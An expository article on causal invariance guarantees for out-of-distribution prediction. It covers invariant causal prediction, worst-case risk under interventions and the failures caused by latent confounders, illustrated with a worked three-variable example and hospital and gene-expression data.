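# Causal invariance guarantees for out-of-distribution generalisation, and why they fail when covariates are latent

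## Distribution shift, environments and what is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data (the training distribution) and the distribution of the data on which people later use the model (the test distribution). Out-of-distribution generalisation is prediction that stays accurate despite such a difference. Standard learning theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn from the same distribution, so its guarantees do not apply under distribution shift. Work on causal inference has produced a different kind of guarantee, based on the idea that a prediction computed from the direct causes of an outcome should stay accurate when everything else about the data changes, because the process that turns those causes into the outcome remains the same. How much this helps in a given case depends largely on whether anyone measured the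 causes.

Hospital data provide clear examples of shift. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) lists differences in staffing, instruments, reimbursement incentives and patient demographics among the sources of shift. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compares three collections of intensive-care records, one Swiss and two American, covering 216,536 stays in total. Depending on the pair of collections compared, 18 to 29 of the 48 measurements that vary during a stay differed significantly in all of mean, variance, minimum and maximum. A neural network trained to predict sepsis on the Swiss records reached an AUROC of 0.627 on one of the American collections, while the same type of network trained on that American collection reached 0.755. (AUROC is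 the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case; guessing gives 0.5.) The gap alone does not show whether the relation between the measurements and sepsis differed, or only the mix of patients, or the way the hospitals labelled their cases. These possibilities call for different remedies, and a causal model is one way to distinguish them.

### Environments and risk

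Y denotes the outcome and X the covariates, the variables available for predicting it. An environment is a source of data with its own joint distribution of X and Y, such as a hospital, a state or an experimental condition. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the examples of data from ten countries, with each data point labelled by country, and economic data divided into blocks of consecutive time points. He distinguishes the observed environments from a much larger set that also includes other countries or the economy in future years. The aim is to use the observed environments to learn a predictor that works across the larger set.

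The risk of a predictor g in environment e is its expected loss there, for squared loss

Rₑ(g) = E[(Y − g(X))²],

where the expectation runs over the distribution of e. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training: pool the data and choose the g with the smallest average error. The causal literature mostly pursues a different target, the worst-case risk, which is the largest value of Rₑ(g) over a stated set of possible test distributions. As Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, point out, ERM is what remains of this problem when the set contains only the training distribution and one replaces the expectation by an average over the sample.

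The guarantee then depends on which set of distributions is chosen. A common choice is a ball around the training distribution, which contains every distribution within some distance of it. A ball limits the size of a shift but not how the shift comes about. Yang and colleagues observe that a ball large enough to cover the realistic shifts may also include shifts that the process behind the data could never produce, while a smaller one may leave out shifts that matter. A causal model instead restricts the set by specifying which parts of the process may change and which may not.

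The worst case is a debatable target. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, concedes that one very noisy environment can dominate the maximum and hide differences between predictors in all the others. He considers averaging over a prior distribution of environments instead, but objects that people can rarely specify such a prior. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, argue that the worst case is often too conservative because new environments are not chosen to make the predictor fail. This seems right for many uses. A worst-case guarantee protects against the hardest environments, but the example below shows that this protection involves a trade-off.

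### Structural causal models and a running example

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term independent of the other noise terms. Each equation is called a mechanism. It runs from causes to effect, so one cannot rearrange it like an algebraic identity. An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. It can be drastic, as when an experimenter holds a variable at a constant value (a do-intervention), or mild, as when a change of conditions shifts or rescales the noise in one equation. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, treat both kinds and require that neither change the equation for Y. Arjovsky lets the variance of the noise in Y change within finite limits, as long as the mean of Y given its direct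 causes stays the same. In both accounts, the environments result from different interventions on a single model.

A model with three equations, adapted from Arjovsky, is enough to show ordinary regression going wrong:

X₁ = N₁

Y = X₁ + N_Y

X₂ = aY + N₂

The three noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. Only the number a changes between environments. For example, Y could be the severity of an illness, X₁ an exposure that causes it, and X₂ a laboratory reading that responds to it on a scale that depends on the laboratory.

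Suppose that a = 1 in the training data. Given X₁, the outcome Y equals X₁ up to noise of variance 1; and X₂ equals Y up to noise of variance 1. The two covariates are equally good readings of Y with independent errors, so least squares averages them and returns 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂. To find its error, substitute the equations:

Y − 0.5X₁ − 0.5X₂ = 0.5N_Y − 0.5N₂,

which has mean square 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The causal predictor, meaning the prediction of Y from its direct causes through the true mechanism, is here simply X₁. Its error is N_Y, with mean square 1. On the training distribution the regression is therefore twice as good, and no amount of further data from that distribution would give anyone a reason to prefer X₁.

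Now let a = −1 in the test environment and keep the fitted coefficients. The error becomes

Y − 0.5X₁ − 0.5X₂ = X₁ + 1.5N_Y − 0.5N₂,

with mean square 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. Someone who ignored both covariates and always predicted 0 would do better, since the variance of Y is 2. The error of X₁ is still N_Y, and its mean square is still 1. For general a the regression fitted at a = 1 has risk (a² − 3a + 3)/2.

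| Value of a at test time | Risk of 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | Risk of X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| −2 | 6.5 | 1 |

The regression predicts better than the causal predictor when a is between about 0.38 and 2.62, and worse outside that range. If a can take any value, every linear predictor that gives X₂ nonzero weight has unbounded worst-case risk, and X₁ is the best of those that give it zero weight. The case for the causal predictor therefore depends on large shifts, and someone with good reason to believe that a will remain near 1 should use X₂.

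Pooling several environments does not fix the regression. On an equal mix of Arjovsky's training environments, a = 10 and a = 20, ERM returns roughly 0.18X₁ + 0.05X₂. Its average risk is below 0.2 in training, but its risk is about 277 if a is later −200. Pooling also discards a clue available from the separate environments. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives a coefficient of about 0.10 in the first environment and about 0.05 in the second, while regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both.

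A set of variables or features is invariant if the distribution of Y given that set is the same in every environment. X₁ is invariant because, given X₁ = x, Y has mean x and variance 1 whatever the value of a. The distribution of Y given X₂ depends on a, so X₂ is not invariant. The pair (X₁, X₂) is not invariant either, although it includes the cause, so adding a variable to an invariant set can destroy the invariance.

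### Haavelmo's autonomy

Economists had this idea in the 1940s. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, credit Trygve Haavelmo with the first formal account of why a model that predicts a target from its direct causes is invariant under interventions on other covariates. Haavelmo called this property autonomy, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch, and illustrated it with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road give an accurate relation between pressure on the throttle and top speed, which is good enough for a driver to use. That relation may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. An equation is autonomous to the degree that it survives changes elsewhere in the system, and Haavelmo called a relation confluent if it comes from combining several equations. The formula 0.5X₁ +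 0.5X₂ is confluent because it depends on the equations for both Y and X₂, and a change to either can make it inaccurate.

Haavelmo thought that separating autonomous relations from confluent ones required knowledge of the subject, not just mathematics or statistics. Later researchers are more hopeful because they have data from more than one environment. Peters and colleagues reasoned from invariance back to causal structure. Their method, invariant causal prediction, searches such data for sets of covariates that pass a test of invariance. Bühlmann suggests that nobody had seriously pursued this direction before because invariance was harder to detect without today's large data sets.

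### Three observation situations

In the running example, the analyst has a column for X₁ and a column for X₂, and only has to decide which to use. Real data often lack a separate column for each relevant variable. The classical guarantees cover data that include every direct cause of Y, and some data in which causes or confounders are missing, but not data that are an unknown function of unmeasured variables.

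A gene-expression table, in which each row is a biological sample and each column is the activity of one gene, comes closest to the first of these conditions. Peters and colleagues analyse such a table, with samples from ordinary cells as one environment and samples from cells that each had a single gene knocked out as the other. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies clearly more in the knockout samples, so its distribution on its own is not invariant. Once they condition on the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, they find no significant difference between the environments. YPL273W is therefore a candidate cause, though failing to reject invariance does not prove that it holds. The assumption that the table includes every direct cause is also an idealisation, because cells contain proteins and other molecules that the table leaves out. Peters and colleagues say that they mainly consider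 the case without hidden variables that influence the target.

Hospital records contain variables that can be causes, such as laboratory values and transfusions, but leave out much that matters. Subasri and colleagues predicted deaths within two weeks among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, and their basic model had 91 covariates, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions and administrative data. Such a record may well lack, for example, how frail the patient looked to the doctor at the bedside. Frailty raises the risk of death and also affects which tests the doctor orders, so it is a hidden confounder, an unmeasured variable that affects both a measured covariate and Y. *Toward universal representations of the living*, an article on moving medical AI between sites, describes an early-warning system whose accuracy in its home hospital comes partly from local patterns in test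 ordering and in how often staff monitor a patient. When the number of certain blood tests changed at one of the Toronto hospitals, the AUROC of Subasri and colleagues' model fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease.

According to *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023), the true causal coefficients no longer satisfy invariance when a latent variable confounds X and Y. This happens because a covariate that shares a hidden cause with Y also carries information about that cause, and the amount can differ between environments. A weaker property, called weak invariance here, may still hold. Under weak invariance, the equation for Y and the distribution of its error are the same in every environment, but the error may be correlated with the covariates. Some guarantees need only this weaker property, but they require other assumptions.

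Arjovsky imagines a classifier trained to distinguish cows from camels in photographs where most cows stand on pasture and most camels in desert. It learns to label green landscapes as cows, and fails on a cow on a beach. The classifier should rely on the animal and ignore the background, but neither is a covariate. The covariates are pixels, and the same pixel can show a hoof in one photograph and sky in the next. Selecting an invariant subset of pixels therefore makes little sense, and Arjovsky asks what a causal graph between pixels would be. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) notes that traditional causal methods assume the variables in the graph are given, whereas with an image one must first construct them.

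The usual formal model has unmeasured latent variables Z, which an unknown mixing function f turns into the data, X = f(Z). *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) divides Z into invariant features, whose relation to Y is fixed across environments, and environmental features, whose relation to Y varies. The animal's shape would belong to the invariant features and the landscape to the environmental ones. In the running example, the analyst would see only f(X₁, X₂), perhaps as a picture of a thousand pixels, together with Y and an environment label. The causal predictor still exists if X₁ can in principle be recovered from the picture, but the analyst cannot exclude X₂ by dropping a column. The model also raises the question of identifiability, which is whether the observed distributions determine the latent variables, at least up to order and scale.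 This question does not arise in the guarantees for measured causes because they assume that the covariates are fully or partially observed, a gap that Rosenfeld and colleagues noted in their paper on online learning.

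## Guarantees when the causes of the outcome are measured

Suppose a table has a column for every direct cause of Y, but nobody knows which columns these are. Data from several environments can often be used to identify them, and predicting Y from them then gives the smallest worst-case risk over a large class of interventions. These two results rest on different assumptions. Knowing the causes does not by itself guarantee low risk on new data, and the proof that the causal predictor is optimal does not show how to find the causes.

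### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues start from a condition on the data that does not mention causes. Their Assumption 1 holds if there is a set S* of covariates and a vector of coefficients γ, nonzero only for members of S*, such that in every environment e

Yᵉ = μ + γ·Xᵉ + εᵉ.

Here μ is a constant. The error εᵉ has mean 0, is independent of the covariates in S*, and has the same distribution in every environment. The covariates may change in any way between environments.

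Proposition 1 in the same paper shows that the direct causes of Y satisfy Assumption 1 in a linear structural causal model whose graph has no cycles, provided that each environment results from interventions on covariates and never on Y. An arrow in the graph runs from each variable to the variables whose equations contain it, so the direct causes of Y are its parents. The equation for Y keeps its coefficients and its noise distribution across environments because no intervention changes it. Since the graph has no cycles, the parents of Y depend only on the noise terms of variables upstream of Y and on whatever values the interventions introduced. The noise in Y is independent of all of these, and therefore of the parents. The equation for Y thus has the form that Assumption 1 requires, with the parents as S*.

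This argument already needs measured covariates. The equation has every parent of Y on its right-hand side. If the table lacks one of them, its contribution becomes part of the error, and the error may then change between environments or depend on the covariates that remain. (Peters and colleagues also extend the method to some models with hidden variables.)

Invariant causal prediction uses the proposition in reverse, to search for the parents:

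1. For each subset S of the covariates, including the empty set, test at level α whether a regression of Y on S has the same coefficients and the same error distribution in every environment.
2. Return the intersection of all the subsets that the test accepts. Call it Ŝ.
3. For each coefficient, return the union of the confidence intervals from the accepted subsets.

Peters and colleagues propose two tests for step 1. The first fits the regression to all environments except one, predicts the outcomes in the remaining environment, and checks whether the prediction errors are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals in each environment with those in the rest. The same procedure works for nonlinear mechanisms with additive noise if a nonlinear regression replaces the linear one.

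The search takes a lot of computation, since p covariates have 2ᵖ subsets, about a million for p = 20. Limiting the size of the subsets shortens the search. So does first selecting a few promising covariates, for example with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The selected covariates must include all the parents, or the guarantee below no longer applies.

### The running example in two environments

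The running example has the equations X₁ = N₁, Y = X₁ + N_Y and X₂ = aY + N₂, with Gaussian noise terms. In environment 1, a = 1 and Var X₁ = 1, as before. In environment 2, exposure varies more between patients (Var X₁ = 4) and the laboratory reports on a different scale (a = 2). With unlimited data, the regressions give the following results.

| Subset | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Result |
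|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Variance of Y: 2 | Variance of Y: 5 | Rejected |
| {X₁} | Coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | Coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | Accepted |
| {X₂} | Coefficient 0.67, residual variance 0.67 | Coefficient 0.48, residual variance 0.24 | Rejected |
| {X₁, X₂} | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | Coefficients 0.2 and 0.4, residual variance 0.2 | Rejected |

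For the pair {X₁, X₂}, the coefficients are 1/(1 + a²) on X₁ and a/(1 + a²) on X₂, and the residual variance is 1/(1+ a²), so the pair fails the invariance test if the size of a changes. Only {X₁} passes, so the method returns X₁.

Now suppose that only a changes and Var X₁ stays at 1. The variance of Y is then 2 in both environments, so the empty set passes along with {X₁}. The intersection is therefore empty, and the method returns no variables. The data do not show that X₁ is a cause, because the same distributions would arise if Y caused X₁ through the equation X₁ = 0.5Y plus noise of variance 0.5.

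If instead only Var X₁ changes and a stays at 1, the accepted subsets are {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}. Their intersection is {X₁}, which is correct, but it excludes X₂ even though no environment provided evidence against including it.

### Coverage and identifiability

The probability that Ŝ contains only members of S* is at least 1 − α, whatever the environments. If the test accepts S*, then S* is one of the sets whose intersection is Ŝ, so Ŝ cannot contain anything outside S*. The test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α. Errors on the other subsets do not matter, so the method needs no correction for multiple testing. The intervals in step 3 cover the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α, because they can fail only if the test rejects S* or the interval computed from S* misses. Both proofs require S* to be one of the subsets that the analyst can test, so every member of S*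 must have a column in the data.

The guarantee limits false discoveries but does not ensure that the method finds anything. With a single environment, the empty set always passes and the answer is always empty. Adding environments can only enlarge the set that the method would return with unlimited data. Theorem 2 of Peters and colleagues gives conditions under which this set contains all the parents of Y, for linear Gaussian models in which the analyst measures every variable. Any one of these is enough:

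- For each covariate there is an environment with a do-intervention on that covariate alone, which holds it at a value other than its usual mean.
- For each covariate there is an environment that rescales or shifts the noise of that covariate alone.
- There are only two environments, and the second rescales or shifts the noise of all the covariates at once, by independent random amounts. The coefficients in the equations for the covariates may change too.

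Without the condition on the mean, the method can miss every cause. Suppose that Y = U + V + N_Y and V = −U + N_V, where U and N_V have the same distribution with mean 0. In ordinary data the effects of U cancel, so Y = N_V + N_Y. Holding U at 0 leaves this unchanged, and holding V at 0 gives Y = U + N_Y, which has the same distribution. The empty set therefore passes in all three environments, and the method finds neither cause. Such exact cancellations are rare, and Peters and colleagues expect that much weaker interventions usually suffice. They prove one result of this kind. Call a parent of Y the youngest if no other parent lies downstream of it. If every other parent has an arrow into the youngest, a single intervention on the youngest identifies all the parents, unless the coefficients happen to cancel. In the running example X₁ is the only parent, so changing its variance was enough.

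Peters and colleagues tested invariant causal prediction on simulated data from 100 kinds of linear Gaussian model, with 1,000 data sets for each. The method kept its rate of false selections at or below the 5% limit they had set. The rates of all the competing methods, which included ordinary regression and several algorithms for learning causal graphs, reached 40% or more. In 23 of the 100 settings, invariant causal prediction recovered exactly the right set of causes more often than any other method. LiNGAM, an algorithm that relies on non-Gaussian noise, did so in 54. Invariant causal prediction is therefore cautious, and a user who needs a complete list of causes may do better with another method.

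An intervention on Y breaks the invariance assumption. The test then tends to reject the set of true parents, and often every other subset as well, in which case the method yields no causal conclusion. If interventions on Y are rare, one can accept a subset that is invariant in all but a few environments. The division into environments must also not depend on Y. For example, dividing patients by the severity of their illness would create differences between the groups that are unrelated to the mechanism.

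### Learning the whole graph from three environments

The results so far mostly concern linear models and the parents of a single variable. In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove that a base environment and two auxiliary ones can be enough to identify the entire causal graph, for mechanisms of almost any shape. Previous results required Gaussian noise or a number of environments that grew with the number of variables.

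They assume that the graph has no cycles and that the noise terms are independent. The function from the noise terms to the variables must be smooth and have a smooth inverse, so that the values of the variables determine those of the noise. The functions in all the equations must be the same in every environment. No unmeasured variable can be a common cause of two measured ones, and there must be no selection bias. The distribution must be faithful to the graph, which means that it has no independences due to accidental cancellation. The distribution of every noise term must change in the auxiliary environments, and the two auxiliary environments must change the noise in sufficiently different ways.

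The proof is easiest to follow with two variables. Let X₁ = S₁ and X₂ = F(X₁, S₂), where S₁ and S₂ are the noise terms. Write p⁰ for the density in the base environment and p¹ and p² for the densities in the auxiliary ones. By the usual formula for a change of variables, log pᵉ(x) is the log density of the noise plus a term that depends only on the mechanisms. That term is the same in every environment, so it drops out of the difference log p⁰(x) − log pᵉ(x). Differentiating this difference with respect to x₂ gives

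(∂s₂/∂x₂) × d/ds₂ [log p⁰(s₂) − log pᵉ(s₂)].

The factor ∂s₂/∂x₂ again depends only on the mechanism, so it cancels in the ratio of the expressions for e = 1 and e = 2. This is why the method uses two auxiliary environments. The ratio is then a function of S₂ alone, so it is independent of X₁. The corresponding ratio for x₁ involves both S₁ and S₂, because X₁ affects X₂, so it depends on X₂. The variable whose ratio is independent of all the others has no effects in the graph. Removing it and repeating the procedure on the remaining variables gives a causal order, from which known methods recover the graph. The two auxiliary environments must differ, because otherwise every ratio would equal 1 and would not distinguish the variables.

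The procedure requires all the variables to be measured, not only the causes of Y, because it compares each ratio with every other variable and a hidden common cause would make the noise terms dependent. It also requires the mechanisms to stay fixed, which rules out the running example, where the coefficient a in the mechanism of X₂ changes.

Montagna and Locatello apply the word "invariance" only to the functions. Their theorem requires the noise in Y to change as well, whereas Assumption 1 of Peters and colleagues requires it to stay the same, so no set of environments can satisfy both. If the mean or variance of the noise in Y changes, the risk of the causal predictor changes too, so a correct graph is not enough for the worst-case guarantee derived below.

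The only empirical evidence comes from simulations. With 3,000 observations per environment, Montagna and Locatello's algorithm had an error in the causal order of about 0.1 for graphs of 3 variables and about 0.3 for graphs of 20, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible). Four established methods that use a single environment did no better than a random order. Montagna and Locatello offer the algorithm mainly as a check on the theory, and they acknowledge that a shift in every noise term is a strong requirement for large graphs.

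### Why the causal predictor minimises the worst-case risk

Once the causes are known, the case for predicting from them rests on a short argument. Bing and colleagues prove it for nonlinear mechanisms, extending a result by Nicolai Meinshausen for linear ones. Let

Y = m(X) + ε,

where X contains all the covariates, the function m depends only on the parents of Y, and ε has mean 0. Consider every do-intervention that sets the whole vector X to a constant x, for all possible values of x. The claim is that m, and no other function, minimises the worst-case squared error over these interventions.

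For any predictor g, the error is Y − g(X) = [m(X) − g(X)] + ε. Squaring it and taking expectations gives

E[(m(X) − g(X))²] + E[ε²] + 2E[(m(X) − g(X))ε].

Under the intervention, X is the constant x. The last term becomes 2(m(x) − g(x))E[ε], which is 0. The variance of ε has not changed, because nobody intervened on Y. The risk of g is therefore

(m(x) − g(x))² + Var ε.

If g = m, the risk is Var ε for every x. If g differs from m at some point, the intervention that sets X to that point gives g a larger risk. So m is the unique minimiser.

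In the running example, the predictor b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ has risk ((1 − b₁)x₁ − b₂x₂)² + 1. Unless b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, the risk has no upper bound as x₁ and x₂ vary.

The proof requires measured covariates in the step where g must match m. A predictor can equal m(x) for every x only if its input includes every coordinate on which m depends. If one parent is missing, two interventions that differ only in that parent give the predictor the same input. The correct predictions differ, so the predictor must be wrong for at least one of them.

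### Invariant sets chosen for prediction

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, reach a similar conclusion without a causal model. They take a set S of covariates for which the distribution of Y given S is the same in every training environment, and assume that it is also the same in the test environment. The test distribution may otherwise differ in any way, subject to a technical condition on densities. Over all such test distributions, the mean of Y given S has the smallest worst-case risk of any continuous predictor.

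For any permitted distribution Q, the proof constructs a distribution P with the same joint distribution of S and Y, but with all the other covariates drawn independently of both. P is also permitted, because the relation between S and Y has not changed. Under P the other covariates contain no information about Y, so no predictor can have lower risk than the average of Y given S, which has the same risk under P as under Q. Any other predictor therefore has at least as much risk under P as the average has under Q. Since this holds for every Q, the other predictor's worst-case risk cannot be lower than the average's.

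In the running example with a = 1, this construction amounts to shuffling the column X₂ among the patients. X₂ still has variance 3 but is now independent of Y. The regression 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ then has a risk of 0.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 2, while the risk of X₁ is still 1.

S can be any set that stays invariant, not just the set of parents, as long as its members are measured in both the training and test data. The weak point is the assumption that S will stay invariant in the test environment, because we can only learn from training data that it has been invariant so far. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no worthwhile guarantee for an unseen environment is possible without such an assumption, and it is hard to see how one could be.

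Their method also picks the accepted subset with the smallest prediction error on held-out training data, whereas invariant causal prediction intersects the accepted subsets. When only a changes in the running example, the accepted subsets are the empty set and {X₁}. Their intersection contains no predictors, while the new rule picks {X₁} and gets a risk of 1 instead of 2. When only Var X₁ changes, the accepted subsets are {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, and the rule picks the pair because its risk is 0.5. The resulting regression, 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, does worse than X₁ alone if a becomes negative later. The rule can exclude a covariate only if its relation to the outcome has already shifted during training. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues recognise this and suggest a more conservative rule for users who need one, such as reporting the predictions of all the accepted subsets.

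The test's significance level sets the balance between the two concerns. As the level approaches 0, the test accepts every subset and the method becomes ordinary pooled regression, while at a high significance level the test accepts none.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average risks. Their model is a more general version of the running example, with a drawn at random for each environment. If a has mean 0 and variance v, the average risk of b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ in the running example is

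1 + (1 − b₁)² + b₂²(1 + 2v).

Any weight on X₂ therefore raises the average risk above 1. If a has mean 1, the regression fitted at a = 1 has an average risk of (1 + v)/2, so it beats the causal predictor when v is below 1. The causal predictor can therefore have the lower risk on average as well as in the worst case, but only when the environments differ enough.

Experiments by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues fit this pattern. In simulations with six covariates, the method recovered an invariant set and beat pooled regression once it had more than four training environments, and with more than five it did as well as a regression on the true causes. On data from schools, where the environments probably did not differ much, it did about as well as pooling. They also used the gene-expression data that Peters and colleagues had analysed, with the same two environments for training. The task was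 to predict the activity of one gene in a held-out cell where another gene, strongly correlated with it, had been knocked out. Pooled regression did well in the 39 problems where the knocked-out gene was a cause of the target. In the 269 where it was not, the invariant subset led to fewer severe errors than pooling, though predicting the average activity also worked comparatively well.

### Which interventions keep the causal predictor optimal

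Bing and colleagues allow interventions of any strength on all covariates at once, which is more than most users need to guard against. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) study how far the set of interventions can be reduced before m stops being the best choice. In their model Y = m(X) + ε, as above, but ε may depend on a hidden variable H that also affects X. The arguments of m must still be measured covariates, so anything unmeasured has to enter the equation for Y through the additive term ε.

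The risk still expands into three terms, and m still has risk Var ε under every intervention on the covariates. Only the term 2E[(m(X) − g(X))ε] can make another predictor g better than m. If ε is correlated with X, g can use X to predict part of ε. An intervention that makes X independent of H, which Christiansen and colleagues call confounding-removing, prevents this. Every g then has a risk of at least Var ε, so one such intervention in the set is enough to make m optimal, whatever the other interventions are.

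Christiansen and colleagues show how to rewrite models in which Y affects a covariate, by treating the noise in Y as the hidden variable. In the running example, X₂ = aY + N₂ depends on N_Y unless a = 0, so the confounding-removing intervention sets a to 0, which removes Y's effect on X₂. Therefore, no predictor has a smaller worst-case risk than X₁ if the possible values of a include 0, even if they include nothing more extreme. If a instead stays between 0.5 and 2, the regression 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ has a worst-case risk of 0.875, and X₁ is no longer the best choice.

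Without a confounding-removing intervention, m can still be optimal. If all predictors are linear and the interventions can make the variance of X arbitrarily large in every direction, m is the unique solution. For weaker interventions another predictor may do better, but it cannot differ much from m. Suppose the worst-case risk of a predictor g is no larger than that of m, and let D be the mean squared difference between g and m under some intervention. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the risk of g under that intervention is at least D + Var ε − 2√(D·Var ε). It is also at most Var ε, so D is at most 4 Var ε.

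The improvement depends on knowing the possible interventions. In the worst case, g does at least as well as m if the actual interventions all belong to the set for which g was optimal. But g can do much worse if some fall outside that set, as 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ does when a becomes negative. The causal predictor therefore suits cases where the list of possible interventions may be incomplete.

### Values outside the training range

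The optimality of m is useful only if the training data determine m. Whether they do depends on the support of X, which is roughly the set of values X can take. Suppose exposure ranges from 0 to 10 in the training data, but a test hospital has patients with an exposure of 20. Many continuous functions agree with m between 0 and 10 but differ from it at 20. Each describes a mechanism that fits the training data perfectly and is invariant across the training environments, so adding environments with the same range of exposure would not help to choose between them.

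Christiansen and colleagues turn this into an impossibility theorem. Let m be any continuous function, and let the interventions move X into a region outside the training support. Then for any predictor and any number c, there is a model with the same training distribution in which the predictor's worst-case risk exceeds the best possible value by at least c. This holds even if the data determine m within the support. The theorem is consistent with the result of Bing and colleagues, because m is still the best predictor under interventions of arbitrary strength, but the training data don't determine its values outside the support.

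Restricting m to a class of functions that are fully determined by their values on the support solves the problem. Linear functions have this property if X varies in every direction, and so do smooth functions that continue linearly beyond the support. NILE, an estimator by Christiansen and colleagues, relies on this linear extrapolation. Training data cannot confirm that m is linear beyond the support, so anyone using NILE needs another reason to assume it.

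A weaker assumption gives an approximate guarantee. Suppose that the slope of m is never more than K and that no test point is further than δ from the support. Choose a predictor g that equals m on the support and also has a slope of at most K. Moving from the nearest point in the support to the test point, m and g can each change by at most Kδ, so they differ by at most 2Kδ. If all the interventions are confounding-removing, the cross term vanishes and the worst-case risk of g exceeds the optimum by at most 4δ²K². If only some are, the bound increases to

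4δ²K² + 4δK√(Var ε).

With K = 1, Var ε = 1 and test points at most half a unit outside the support, the excess is at most 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. The optimal risk is 1, so the guarantee is weak even this close to the support.

None of this is necessary inside the support if the data determine m there. When every parent of Y is measured and no hidden variable affects both the parents and Y, a sufficiently flexible regression of Y on its parents recovers m. Christiansen and colleagues allow for hidden confounders, so they have to assume that something other than ordinary regression identifies m.

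## What fails when some causes are unmeasured

Suppose a direct cause U of Y is unmeasured. The distribution of Y given all its causes, including U, is still the same in every environment. But we can't condition on U, so in practice we have to use the distribution of Y given only its measured causes. Whether that distribution is invariant depends on how U relates to the measured causes.

The unmeasured cause U may be unrelated to the measured causes, a mediator between a measured cause and Y, or a confounder that affects both a measured cause and Y. The simplest model of each case has one measured covariate X and independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1.

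| Unmeasured cause U | Equations | Y given X if the noise in X changes | Y given X if the mechanism of U changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to X | X = N_X, U = N_U, Y = X + U + N_Y | Stays the same | Same slope, but the intercept or the spread changes |
| Mediator | X = N_X, U = X + N_U, Y = U + N_Y | Stays the same | The slope can change too |
| Hidden confounder | U = N_U, X = U + N_X, Y = X + U + N_Y | Changes | Changes |

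### Unrelated causes and mediators

An unmeasured cause U that is unrelated to X acts as extra noise. Given X = x, the outcome Y has mean x and variance 2, and changes to X don't alter this. Invariance fails only if the distribution of U shifts. *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference* (Christiansen and Peters, 2018) gives an example in which the mean of U differs between two points in time. The mean of Y given X = x is x + E[U], so it differs too, and a test of invariance with enough data rejects {X} even though X is a cause.

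The damage to prediction is limited, because the slope is still 1. If the variance of U rises from 1 to 4, the risk of predicting Y by X rises from 2 to 5, but no other function of X would do better. If the mean of U rises by 2 instead, predictions are too low by 2 on average and the risk rises to 6. Correcting the intercept would fix this, but estimating the correction requires some outcomes from the new environment.

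When the hidden variable U is a mediator, substituting its equation gives Y = X + N_U + N_Y. The error N_U + N_Y is independent of X, so the distribution of Y given X is invariant, although X is only an indirect cause. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, prove a general version of this for hidden causes that do not confound. They show that Y is invariant given a set that contains its measured direct causes and the measured causes of any hidden mediators. The measured direct causes alone are not enough in the example, because there are none, and the marginal distribution of Y changes whenever the variance of X does.

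The proof also requires that no environment changes the mechanism of a hidden variable. Suppose an exposure X causes inflammation U, which causes the illness Y. If one hospital gives all its patients an anti-inflammatory drug, the relation between exposure and illness changes there, even though inflammation causes illness as before. Someone who sees only X and Y cannot distinguish this from a change in the mechanism of Y.

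### When the measured direct causes are enough

Invariant causal prediction rests on a condition that Peters and colleagues call Assumption 1. Their Proposition 4 shows that, in linear models whose graph has no cycles, the measured direct causes of Y, with their true coefficients, satisfy this assumption if no hidden variable is a direct cause of Y. Hidden variables may then affect any number of covariates and shift between environments, because the equation for Y does not contain them.

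If some hidden variables do affect Y directly, the proposition requires three things:

- Each environment results from do-interventions or from milder ones, such as changes to the noise.
- No environment intervenes on Y, on a hidden direct cause of Y, or on anything upstream of such a hidden cause.
- No path that transmits dependence connects a measured direct cause of Y with a hidden one.

A path here is a chain of arrows that can be followed in either direction. A variable is a collider on a path if two of the path's arrows point into it. A path without colliders transmits dependence, but a path with a collider transmits none as long as we don't condition on the collider or anything downstream of it.

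The proof combines the hidden causes and the noise in Y into one error term. The distribution of this error stays fixed because interventions upstream are banned, and the error is independent of the measured causes because there are no connecting paths. Assumption 1 requires only these two properties.

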